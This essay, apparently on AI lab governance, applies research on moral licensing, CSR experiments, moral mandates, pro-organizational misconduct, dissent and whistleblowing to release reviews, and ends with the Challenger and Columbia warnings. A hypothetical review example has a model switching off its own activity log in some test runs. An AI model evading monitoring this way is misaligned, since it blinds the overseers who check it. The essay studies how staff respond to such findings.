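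If the explanation is right, private self-satisfaction matters less at a lab than a public record of caution. Colleagues might let a safety lead with such a record approve a thin evaluation, when they would question anyone else who did so. No one has tested this, and the observers in these experiments were mostly strangers who knew nothing else about the person.

Good deeds can also make people behave better. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, by Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, combined 217 effects from 31,242 participants. It found reliable licensing only in studies that measured bad acts, such as cheating (g = 0.25). In studies that followed a small request for help with a larger one, people who had agreed to the first were more likely to agree to the second, and this effect was bigger (g = 0.44). For example, people who had agreed to promote a blood drive were more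 likely to sign up to give blood.

Both patterns could occur at a lab. Skipping a required test is a bad act, so licensing might apply. Agreeing to a two-week delay after agreeing to a two-day one looks more like the blood drive. Some earlier experiments suggest that good deeds lead to more good deeds when they require sacrifice, but license lapses when they don't. On that reading, the expensive safety measures that Dario Amodei listed in Anthropic's defense would make a later pause more likely, and a mission statement, which requires no sacrifice, would make it less likely. But Donnelly and colleagues list sacrifice as one of several proposed conditions and say that nobody understands these conditions well.

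### Two field experiments that disagree

Laboratory tasks are a poor guide to how people treat an employer, so two teams of economists and management researchers set up firms and hired real workers. They reached opposite conclusions about whether corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning a company's efforts to benefit society, changes how honestly employees behave.

List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, to transcribe text from images. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, they paid part of the wage in advance to make cheating tempting. Workers could keep the advance and do nothing, or report that a readable image was unreadable. Some workers learned that the firm gave money to UNICEF's education programs. In the published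 version, with more than 1,500 workers, 24% more employees shirked when the firm used CSR. An earlier working paper reported 20% with more than 3,000 workers, and both sets of figures are still cited.

In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2018) used the same marketplace to hire 697 people to make five market-research calls each for an eyewear company. Workers could not know that the researchers owned all five phone numbers and let every call go to voicemail. The researchers could therefore check each worker's reports, and they found that more than 60% of workers misreported at least once. Workers who read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold misreported an average of 0.65 fewer calls out of five than those who read about a buy-one-get-one-free offer. Signing an honor code had a similar effect (0.54 fewer).

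| | List and Momeni | Burbano and Chiles |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Transcribing images | Five phone calls, with a voicemail if nobody answered |
| Employer's good deed | Cash for UNICEF, which some workers learned was "on behalf of" the workers | Free glasses for a child with each pair sold |
| Payment | Partly in advance | Afterwards, with a bonus for each survey response reported |
| Misconduct | Keeping the advance without finishing, or calling readable images unreadable | Reporting calls the worker had not made, or inventing survey responses |
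| Result of the good deed | 24% more workers shirked | Fewer false call reports, no change in false bonus claims |

Burbano and Chiles attribute the disagreement to one phrase. In an early version of List and Momeni's paper, CSR had a statistically significant effect on misconduct only when the firm said it donated "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". This fits the theory of licensing, in which people need to feel that they themselves have done something good. Callers may not feel generous just because their company gives away glasses. When Burbano and Chiles surveyed about 200 full-time employees on an imaginary version of the job, the company's generosity did not make them more likely to feel that they were doing good by working there.

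The wording can explain why licensing disappeared, but not why workers became more honest. For that, Burbano and Chiles point to moral obligation. In their survey, people who thought the company was doing good said they would feel worse about lying to it and be less likely to do it, while people who read about the donated glasses and did not think the company was doing good said they would be more likely to lie. However, respondents rated the company's goodness after saying whether they would lie, so some may have rated it lower to excuse themselves. In the field experiment, CSR also did not reduce the more serious kind of lie, in which workers made up survey answers to claim a bonus.

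Workers who said they volunteered for charity misreported more calls. This result favors licensing at the personal level, but people willing to make up phone calls may also have lied about volunteering.

Lab employees resemble List and Momeni's workers in that their employers credit them personally with doing good, in this case by helping to make AI go well. They also resemble the people in Burbano and Chiles' survey who believed in the company and felt they owed it honesty. At most, the two experiments suggest that the effect of a good cause depends on whether employees take the moral credit themselves and whether they think the employer deserves their honesty. If the second factor matters as much as Burbano and Chiles suggest, a lab could get less honest safety reports from staff who stop believing in its public purpose.

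The workers in the two misconduct experiments had not chosen their employer for its mission. Burbano and Chiles revealed the donation only after people had accepted the job. Many people join AI labs because of the mission, which changes who works there. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List advertised data-entry work. Chicago Booth reports that mentioning the work's social purpose drew 26% more interested people, and that those who took the job worked faster and for longer hours. Random assignment makes the two misconduct experiments convincing, but it also excludes the effect of people choosing a lab for its mission.

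### When the outcome matters more than the procedure

In a release review, a lab tests its model, compares the results with its criteria, and decides whether to launch. The review protects the public only if people are willing to accept a decision they dislike. Research on moral mandates suggests that people who are morally certain of the right answer are less willing to do so.

Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, gave each of 136 undergraduates one of 12 versions of a newspaper account of a murder trial. Some readers learned facts, unknown to the police, that made the defendant obviously guilty or obviously innocent, while for others his guilt was unclear. The detective lied about his informer's record when he applied for a search warrant in half of the versions and told the truth in the other half. The jury convicted in some versions and acquitted in others.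 Readers then rated how fair the outcome was, from −4 to +4.

When readers knew whether the defendant was guilty, their ratings depended far more on whether the verdict was correct (41% of the variation) than on the procedure (3%). The detective's lie mattered only when guilt was ambiguous. Readers then rated the outcome 1.04 on average after a proper investigation and −0.41 after an improper one, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

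Lying for a warrant was perhaps too mild an offense, so Skitka and Houston tested a more serious one with 123 more students. This time the defendant always died, either by execution after a proper trial or because a victim's father shot him on the way into court. Students who knew he was guilty rated the two deaths about equally fair, and those who knew he was innocent rated them about equally unfair. Students who didn't know whether he was guilty rated execution after a trial (0.35) much fairer than the shooting (−1.29).

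Readers' opinion of the procedure also depended on the result. They rated the investigation and trial of a guilty man as fairer when he was convicted (1.06) than when he was acquitted (−0.09), though the steps were the same. They had noticed the detective's lie, since they rated investigations that included it lower overall.

These results predict that only employees who are unsure about a launch will care much about the quality of the release review. Those who are sure that the launch is right will think an approval fair even if the reviewers skipped some tests. If a careful review blocks the launch, they will start to find fault with the review, for example by saying that the threshold was arbitrary or that the testers don't understand the product. Employees who are sure that the model is dangerous will treat an approval as illegitimate however thorough the review was.

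That last group could be large when test results fall into Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity". If staff recognize the ambiguity, the review should influence them in the cases where the lab most needs it. But conviction can make people certain even when the evidence is ambiguous. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, a literature review by Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), reports a correlation of r = 0.50 between how strongly people hold a moral conviction on an issue and how far they regard their own position as objective fact. If both scores followed a bell curve, about two thirds of people in the upper half for conviction would also be in the upper half for treating their view as fact.

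The first trial experiment had about 11 readers for each version, so its failure to find an effect of procedure is weak evidence that there was none. In the trial experiments, students rated the fairness of a story and made no decisions themselves. They also knew for certain whether the defendant was guilty, while no one at a lab knows for certain whether a model is safe.

Skitka and colleagues describe an experiment by Mullen and Nadler in which participants read about a legal decision and filled in a questionnaire with a pen they were supposed to return. They stole the pen more often if the decision went against their moral convictions. This is actual behavior, though minor, and it suggests that people who think an authority got a moral question wrong feel less bound even by unrelated rules.

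Some people who follow the labs closely don't fit this pattern. Oliver Habryka agreed with Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause but still objected to the broken promise. If the moral mandate effect holds, people with strong convictions are unlikely to separate outcome from procedure the way Habryka did.

### Resisting authority and colleagues

The certainty that makes people impatient with procedure also makes them hard to intimidate. Skitka and colleagues found that people with strong moral convictions on an issue give less weight to what authorities decide and are less likely to go along with a majority, even when they have to disagree in public. After the US Supreme Court let states decide whether to legalize physician-assisted suicide, people's acceptance of the ruling depended mainly on their moral convictions about the practice, and less on how legitimate they had thought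 the Court was beforehand. People with strong convictions also feel obliged to act on them and dislike compromise.

Moral conviction at a lab can work for or against a pause. Managers and colleagues should find it harder to dissuade an engineer who is morally certain that a model is too dangerous to release, but a safety committee should also find it harder to stop an executive who is equally certain that the world needs the model. Dislike of compromise may be a particular problem for pauses, because there are many options between launching and not launching, such as a smaller release or a few more weeks of tests.

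It matters a great deal which opinion people have moralized. Skitka and colleagues insist on measuring conviction about a specific position, and Skitka and Houston explain that a general value predicts little because people express it selectively. Someone who holds human life sacred may oppose abortion and then feel little pressure to oppose the death penalty as well. An engineer who cares deeply about safe AI could likewise express that value by working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and feel no need to take a stand on next month's launch. A survey that found strong mission conviction at a lab would therefore not show whether its staff would fight for a delay, fight against one or leave the matter to others.

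### The halo around charities

Experiments with students and online workers leave out what happens when a whole organization believes in its own goodness for years. Research on charities comes closer. In *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness* (2025), de Bruin Cardoso, Kaptein and Meijs propose that an NGO's members can come to glorify it, and that this halo leads to misconduct in three ways:

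- Moral justification: members put the mission before everything else, so the end justifies the means.
- Moral superiority: they rank the organization's own morals above the law or the norms of the surrounding society.
- Moral naivety: they trust their colleagues so much that they neglect the management of ethics and dismiss signs of wrongdoing.

Each has a counterpart at an AI lab. Moral justification resembles the comparative-safety argument. A lab that ignored a regulator because it thought it understood the technology better would show moral superiority. Moral naivety would lead a lab to skip an independent check because it trusts its own people to be careful. It could also lead a lab to underestimate its own risk when applying the earlier decision rule.

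*How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (De Bruin Cardoso et al., 2024) looks for the halo in interviews with 34 NGO staff and volunteers, who described 151 cases of unethical behavior of 17 types. The paper relates 92% of the cases to the halo: 22% through moral justification, 25% through moral superiority and 45% through moral naivety.

The 92% is a share of the misconduct that 34 people happened to describe, as the researchers classified it. It doesn't mean that 92% of NGOs or their employees behave badly, or that 92% of the misconduct would disappear if members thought less of themselves. The interviews averaged more than four cases each, so many cases come from the same person's memory and perhaps the same organization.

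More seriously, the study has no comparison group. The researchers did not ask the same questions at banks or construction firms, where staff also trust their friends and excuse people who bring in results. Nor did they compare NGOs with a strong halo to NGOs with a weak one. They collected only cases of misconduct, so they have no record of times when pride in the mission stopped someone from doing wrong. If members of well-run charities think just as highly of their organizations, the halo can't explain why some charities behave well and others badly. The interviews are best read as describing how people in committed organizations explain misconduct after the fact.

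Even so, the most common of the three routes in these interviews was failing to check on colleagues who were assumed to be good. This differs from the familiar worry that believers will knowingly do harm for the cause. If the same is true of AI labs, sincere people who never consciously trade safety for the mission could still miss a warning because nobody thought it necessary to look.

### From small acts to a release decision

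Most of these studies concern small acts by individuals, such as cheating on a short task or keeping a pen. A decision to release a frontier model takes weeks, involves many people and a lot of money, and may later be examined in court. Those pressures, or the greater thought people give to big decisions, may outweigh an effect found in people doing a ten-minute job for a firm they don't know.

The misconduct in both field experiments also hurt the employer and saved the worker some effort, whereas releasing a model too early usually seems, at the time, to help the employer. Psychologists study misconduct meant to help an employer separately, as unethical pro-organizational behavior. It may well have different causes, because loyalty to an employer, which discourages cheating it, could encourage misconduct on its behalf.

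These are good reasons not to apply the effect sizes to a lab, but a small effect on individuals may not be small in a group if everyone shares the belief that causes it. Suppose five reviewers vote on whether to block an unsafe model, and each independently has a 70% chance of voting correctly. A majority will block it about 84% of the time. If a shared faith in the lab's care lowers each reviewer's chance to 60%, a majority will block it only 68% of the time, so a 10-point drop for each reviewer becomes a drop of about 15 points for the committee. If a shared fear of catastrophe instead raises each reviewer's chance to 80%, the committee will block the model 94% of the time.

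Of the three effects, moral licensing is the least likely to matter here, because the corrected estimates are small or uncertain and the best-supported version requires an audience. Research on the NGO halo covers organizations more similar to AI labs but can't establish cause. The moral mandate effect applies most directly, since it concerns how people judge an official procedure that gives them an answer they don't want, which happens whenever a review recommends delay.

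A lab could easily test whether belief in the mission biases how its own staff judge procedures. It could show employees the same account of a release review, including its tests and gaps, but tell a random half that the release was approved and the rest that it was delayed, then ask how thorough the review was. If the employees most committed to the mission rated the review as more thorough when it ended in approval, they would be judging the procedure by its outcome. The opposite result would also mean that conviction was distorting their judgment, but in favor of caution.

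## Whether committed employees object or stay silent

An engineer who leaves a bad result out of a test report so that her company can launch on time may believe she is helping the company. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) call this unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*. If commitment encourages UPB, it probably also discourages internal safety objections, since hiding a bad result and keeping quiet about it both spare the organization bad news. But people who care about an organization also have more reason to stop it from making a serious mistake, and separate research finds that they sometimes try.

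### Wrongdoing on the employer's behalf

One well-known example of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which senior engineers built a device that manipulated emissions tests so the company's cars would pass. Most researchers measure UPB with a questionnaire that Umphress and colleagues published in 2010. Some studies use it to ask employees what they would be willing to do, and others use it to ask what they have done (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors’ work attitudes, behaviors, and performance*). Both approaches rely on employees' own reports, and someone who would deceive customers for an employer might also deceive a researcher.

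*Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) combined 31 samples totaling 8,861 participants. Organizational identification correlated with unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB) at r = 0.19 after correction for unreliable measurement, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.125 to 0.251. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 employees in the upper half for identification would be in the upper half for UPB, compared with 44 in the lower half for identification. A manager who knows that an engineer identifies strongly with her company can therefore predict very little about whether she would hide a test result.

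A weak tendency could still matter in an organization whose employees identify strongly with it. Suppose 10% of ordinary employees would withhold a damaging result, and everyone at a lab identifies with their employer one standard deviation more than the average employee does. If identification causes the behavior, about 13% of the lab's staff would withhold the result. Three extra people in every hundred would be a real problem, but they wouldn't explain why a whole lab ignored a warning.

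Self-interest seems to predict UPB better than devotion does. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) compared UPB's correlations with two groups of traits and attitudes: those that suggest a wish to help the employer and those that suggest self-interest. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.09 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. An employee who hides a bad result to protect a launch may therefore be thinking mainly of her bonus. These motives are hard to separate at an AI lab, because a successful launch can both advance the mission and enrich employees who own shares.

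Part of mission conviction may even restrain UPB. *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)* (Luan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) pooled data from 20,957 people and found that identification with an organization was associated with more UPB, while moral identity, meaning how central being a good person is to someone's self-image, was associated with less. Someone who joined a lab to protect humanity could easily score high on both. But high ideals don't guarantee ethical behavior. Bingham told BYU News that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had been a "high-mission, strong-values organization".

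### When loyal members dissent

Research on groups has usually found that people who identify strongly with a group also follow its norms. Packer (2008), in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, proposed the normative conflict model to explain why some of them don't. It works like this:

1. A group has a norm. A lab, for example, might launch on schedule unless somebody proves that the model is dangerous.
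2. A member compares the norm with some other standard, especially the good of the group.
3. If she sees no conflict, strong identification leads her to conform.
4. If she thinks the norm harms the group, strong identification gives her a reason to challenge it, because she cares what happens to the group. Packer calls this dissent.
5. A weakly identified member who dislikes the norm has less reason to fight it and may simply distance himself from the group, which Packer calls disengagement.

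Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, tested the model in four studies. In the first, they asked people about past disagreements in their groups, and members who identified strongly with their group said they had spoken up for its good. In the next two, both experiments, they asked some participants to think about how a norm could harm their group and others to think about how the same norm could harm individuals. Strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group but not after thinking about harm to individuals. The last study, which was correlational, found the same pattern in the opinions people expressed in what they believed was an online chat room.

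Committed staff at a lab should therefore respond more to "this schedule will make us release something we can't control" than to "this schedule is exhausting the test team". But a dangerous release mostly harms people outside the lab, and the experiments did not compare harm to the group with harm to outsiders. Employees might see danger to the public as harm to their lab because they think the lab exists to protect the public. Or they might only fear a scandal, in which case they would object more to embarrassing models than to dangerous ones.

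Timing may also matter. *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* starts from the idea that people who identify strongly with a group want to keep it stable in the short term and improve it in the long term. Two experiments changed how abstractly participants were thinking. At a lab, asking why the company tests its models at all would be abstract, and asking how to finish the tests by Friday would be concrete. Strong identifiers were more willing to dissent than weak identifiers when thinking abstractly, but conformed as much or more when thinking concretely. If the same is true at AI labs, the last few days before a launch are a bad time to ask the most committed employees for their doubts.

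Dissent doesn't always favor caution. *Loyal rebels?* applies the model to constructive deviance, in which employees break their organization's rules with honorable intentions. An employee who believes in the mission might defy a launch deadline because they think it harms the mission, but they might also skip a mandatory safety test for the same reason.

### Who reports wrongdoing

Researchers define whistleblowing as reporting wrongdoing in one's organization to someone with the power to act on it. Most whistleblowing is internal, so it resembles an internal safety objection more than the word suggests. The main difference is that an engineer who thinks a model is unsafe may not be accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

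Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, describe the decision to report wrongdoing as a conflict between fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, and loyalty, which favors one's own group. They asked online workers to write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty or the reverse, and then say how likely they would be to report offenses ranging from stealing a dollar to a fatal stabbing. Those who argued for fairness were more willing to report, both in the first experiment with 142 people (d = 0.47) and in a repeat with 151 (d = 0.36). The essays had the largest effect when the offender was a friend or relative and no clear effect when the offender was a stranger.

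Another of their experiments measured behavior. After writing about either fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers, 157 people saw sloppy typing that they believed a previous worker had done. Those who wrote about fairness were more willing to report the worker for breaking the rules and to recommend a ban from future studies (d = 0.37). None of these experiments included a neutral group, so they can't show whether loyalty discourages people from speaking up or thinking about fairness encourages them to. The experiments also concerned loyalty to people, and an engineer may feel loyal to the colleague who ran a careless test without feeling loyal to the lab's mission.

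*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) uses a survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Among those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity, it compares 1,764 who reported it to someone in authority with 1,312 who reported it to nobody. Each additional point on a scale of concern for others multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, while each point on a scale of loyalty concerns multiplied them by 0.88. For an employee with a 57% chance of reporting, the overall share in these two groups, one more point of concern for others would raise the chance to 64%, and one more point of loyalty concerns would lower it to 54%.

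The questions behind these scales matter more than their names. The loyalty scale measured whether employees worried that a report would damage the agency's reputation, get someone in trouble or make them look disloyal. The scale for concern for others measured something close to mission conviction, including how much public service meant to employees and whether they would make enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency. It seems that employees who believed in their public mission were more likely to report, while those who feared that reporting would hurt the agency were less likely to.

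These are correlations, and people answered after the event, so some who had reported wrongdoing may have described themselves as public-spirited to match. The link with loyalty concerns became marginal once Dungan and colleagues controlled for the frequency and cost of the wrongdoing. Most cases concerned waste, and only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety. People who doubted that the problem was serious or provable were also less likely to report it, and each additional point on that scale was associated with 17% lower odds of reporting. Such doubt is common at AI labs, where a worrying test result may be a fluke.

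People's statements about whether they would report wrongdoing are a poor guide to whether they do. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 9.4% of people blew the whistle when they had the chance, and a 2005 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran which found that the factors behind intentions don't always match those behind actual reporting. In the federal survey, employees who had witnessed wrongdoing and feared reprisal were less willing to report a hypothetical offense, but fear of reprisal did not predict whether they had reported the real one. A lab will therefore learn little about whether its staff will speak up about a dangerous model by asking them.

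Employees often feel closer to their team than to the organization. *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) used the same federal survey and a separate experiment with written scenarios. It found that members of close-knit teams were less likely to report a teammate and more likely to report an outsider. Bergemann and Aven suggest that a close team protects its own members but also supports a member who speaks up about someone else. If so, a close-knit safety team would readily challenge a product team's launch plan but might overlook gaps in its own tests. Strong belief in a shared mission could make the whole lab feel like one team, which would discourage employees from reporting colleagues.

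### Loyalty to humanity

Waytz and colleagues suggest that people might report wrongdoing more if they saw reporting as a "larger loyalty" to society instead of their immediate group. AI labs seem well placed to encourage this view, since their missions already name humanity as the beneficiary. Sophie Zhang, who accused Facebook in 2020 of letting politicians misuse its platform, described being caught between loyalty to the company and loyalty to the world.

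*Conflicting Loyalties* (van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) proposes that abstract thinking draws attention to large groups such as society and away from one's colleagues. In one experiment, 192 online workers wrote about loyalty or fairness and then judged an offense said to have happened either a day or a year earlier, since people think more abstractly about distant events. Workers who had written about loyalty rated the offense as a clearer breach of the rules when it was a year old (5.09 on a seven-point scale) than a day old (4.44). Those who had written about fairness showed the reverse. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference among loyalty writers was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in a single direction.

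In a further study, van Houwelingen and colleagues asked 355 people how strongly they identified with all humanity and how acceptable they found whistleblowing in two stories. The two answers were almost unrelated overall (r = 0.06), though there was a link among people who valued loyalty highly. Employees who care about humanity therefore may not speak up on its behalf, perhaps because they believe their lab's success serves humanity best.

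### Whether managers listen

Committed employees who object still have to persuade managers, who are often committed too. The evidence from whistleblowing is indirect. According to Bergemann and Aven, employees generally go to outside authorities only after reporting a problem internally without success. Of the 359 federal employees who reported to an outside body such as law enforcement or the press, 272 had also reported internally. Another 1,405 reported only internally, but managers didn't necessarily fix those problems, since some of the employees may have given up.

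Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) note in a review that people who took part in questionable conduct often denigrate those who speak out against it. A manager who has spent months preparing a launch is in a similar position when an engineer calls it unsafe, even if nobody has done anything wrong. The manager may also misread the engineer's motives. In *Redefining Loyalty*, Loustau and Young surveyed 89 Republicans who supported Kamala Harris in the 2024 US presidential election and 340 who supported Donald Trump. The Harris supporters considered themselves much more loyal to the party than the Trump supporters considered them. Backing the other party's candidate is a far greater breach than questioning a launch date, so the gap at a lab is probably smaller. But an engineer who thinks she is defending the mission could still sound to her manager as if she has stopped believing in it.

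The same survey also found that Trump supporters felt warmer toward dissenters they considered loyal. If managers react the same way, a warning from a clearly committed employee should get a better hearing than the same warning from a known skeptic.

### When commitment produces an objection

The studies of dissent and reporting suggest a testable prediction. Commitment should lead people to object when they see the danger as a betrayal of the mission, and to keep quiet when the objection itself seems to threaten the mission. In symbols, an employee objects if

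c(R − O) + b > 0

Here c is her commitment, R is the damage she expects the release to do to the mission, and O is the damage she expects her objection to do. Everything else goes into b, which is positive if professional duty and habit outweigh the personal downsides of speaking, and negative if they don't. Greater commitment can push her toward objecting or toward silence, because c multiplies the difference between R and O, which can be positive or negative. A study that averaged over both situations could find almost no relationship between commitment and objections even if commitment mattered a lot in each.

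Researchers could test the prediction by measuring employees' commitment, randomly varying which of two threats to the mission they read about, and recording who objects. The prediction fails if the most committed employees object more than others in both conditions, or less in both.

In a hypothetical release review with invented numbers, two engineers find nine days before launch that a new model switched off its own activity log in 6 of 200 test runs. Dana joined the lab for its mission (c = 1), and Luis is there mostly for the work (c = 0.2). Both estimate the damage from a release at R = 6.

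In one version, the head of the review first reads out the lab's promise not to release models that evade monitoring and asks what would break that promise. The engineers see little harm in objecting (O = 2). If reporting such results is a routine part of their job (b = 1), Dana's total is 5 and Luis's is 1.8, so both object.

In the other version, the review begins with news that a less careful rival will launch next week. The head of the review says that the lab could lose its lead if it delays, and that a leaked dispute would weaken its influence over regulation. The test result is the same, but objecting now looks worse for the mission than releasing the model (O = 8). Dana's total falls to −1, and she marks the result for follow-up after the launch. Luis does what his job requires and thinks less about the race, so his total is 0.6 and he still objects.

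If speaking up is risky for their careers (b = −1), the outcomes change:

| | The release seems to betray the mission | The objection seems to threaten the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking up is routine | Dana and Luis both object | Only Luis objects |
| Speaking up is risky | Only Dana objects | Neither objects |

A lab where speaking up is dangerous depends on people like Dana, but it can also lose their objections most easily by persuading them that a delay would hurt the mission, as the comparative-safety belief does. Dana might still speak if she could ask for something smaller. If she thought a three-day delay to rerun the tests would harm the mission only by O = 4, her total in the second version would be 3 with routine reporting and 1 with risky reporting, so she would object in either case.

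## How NASA, the Manhattan Project and other committed organizations handled warnings

Companies tend to last when their employees feel strongly attached to them, at least while the companies are young. The best-known evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, led by James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton. It tracked 167 high-tech firms in Silicon Valley from 1994, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*. Baron and his colleagues' paper *The Road Taken* sorts founders' plans by what ties employees to the firm, how managers control the work, and how the firm selects people. In the "commitment" model, employees stay because they feel emotionally attached to the firm, colleagues and culture keep them in line, and founders hire people who fit in. The other four models (star, engineering, bureaucracy and autocracy) rely more on interesting work,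 formal rules, close supervision or pay.

None of the commitment firms failed during the study, according to Adam Grant's book *Originals* (2016), and they were more likely than the other firms to go public. *When (Organizational) Change Hurts* (Hsu, Baron and colleagues) found that firms that changed their founder's model were three times as likely to fail as those that kept it. Changing the model was even more disruptive than replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007).

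These are correlations, and a firm may change its model because it is already in trouble. The study also measured attachment to a company, which need not involve any moral purpose. Still, it suggests that the leaders of a committed AI lab have a business reason to protect their employees' faith in it. That could discourage a pause if stopping looked like an admission that the lab had been wrong, or encourage one if the employees had joined because of safety.

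A firm's survival doesn't show that it listens to warnings, however. For that, the best records come from investigations of organizations that failed to.

### Challenger: an objection that held for two hours

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments, and cold rubber seals more slowly. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F, hot gas had leaked past the first seal in both boosters. Roger Boisjoly had inspected that hardware, and he writes in *Telecon Meeting* that he fought the launch because he remembered what he saw. He had already warned his managers in a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that they risked losing a flight.

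The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening from testimony. In a conference call that began at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. At that point the objection had worked, because it had reached people with authority who were unwilling to override it.

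Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, used photographs and a sketch to argue against launching until they realized nobody was listening. As Boisjoly remembered it, no engineer spoke in favor of launching, but no one else kept arguing against it. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

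Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Such a reversal can change the decision even if nobody changes their mind about the evidence. If everyone on the call had thought a seal had a 30% chance of failing, they would have stopped under a rule that required proof of safety but launched under one that required proof of danger. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that proving danger was impossible. Five other joints held during the fatal launch, so an engineer who had proved that every joint would fail would have been wrong.

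The engineers' case had weaknesses. Boisjoly admitted on the call that he couldn't quantify his concern, and gas had leaked past a seal even on a flight launched at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. He denied that he had pressed Thiokol to reconsider.

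Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, then decided not to pass the warning further up. Late that night he and Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, to say that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said, with hindsight, that he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

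It is hard to find evidence that belief in the mission drove the decision to launch Challenger. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves and recommended launching to accommodate a major customer, an ordinary commercial motive. Deference also mattered. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, believed that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it, so he didn't go over their heads.

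### How a leaking seal became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argued that the disaster had been years in the making and that nobody had to knowingly break a rule. She called the process normalization of deviance, which means coming to accept a departure from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. It went roughly like this:

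1. A shuttle returned with damage to a seal that the design did not allow for.
2. Engineers studied the damage and concluded that there was still a margin of safety.
3. Managers formally accepted the risk.
4. The next flights came back safely, so the damage became part of what everyone expected.
5. When worse damage appeared, engineers compared it with the recent damage instead of the original design.

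The commission's evidence fits this account well. Since 1982, NASA had listed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a primary seal failed in 1985, Mulloy's office placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The booster project didn't classify seal erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have alerted Aldrich. The night before the launch, Thiokol's managers reassured themselves that a seal could survive three times the worst erosion so far, although the design allowed for none.

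Vaughan's account gives the engineers a role in what happened. The chart Boisjoly presented that evening included the reasons for continuing to fly, and he testified that these reasons had made him comfortable with launches in normal weather. He objected when the cold went beyond the conditions of past flights.

Past success is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Mulloy cited 24 successful flights, but if each launch had a 4% chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance of getting through 24 in a row (0.96 to the power of 24). NASA's managers thought the record showed that the seals were safe. This differs from moral licensing, in which they would have thought their record had earned them a shortcut. An AI lab could make the same mistake without any belief in a mission, for example by releasing several models whose monitoring had a known gap and treating the lack of visible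 harm as proof that the gap didn't matter.

### Columbia: the photographs nobody took

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after liftoff. Analysts spotted the strike on film the next day but couldn't see the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) counts three separate requests for images and at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage.

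Two managers passed the requests for images to the Defense Department, which began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images. They said no, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the engineers analyzing the strike, even though they wanted the images.

When those engineers heard about the refusal, they understood that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for photographs. The burden of proof had been reversed again, this time over a request for information. The engineers needed the photographs to find out how bad the damage was, but they couldn't get them without first showing that it was bad.

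Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team, drafted an email to his managers that described the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible". In it, he mentioned the posters around NASA that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day someone from mission operations offered to pursue the images, but he declined because he thought the managers had already decided.

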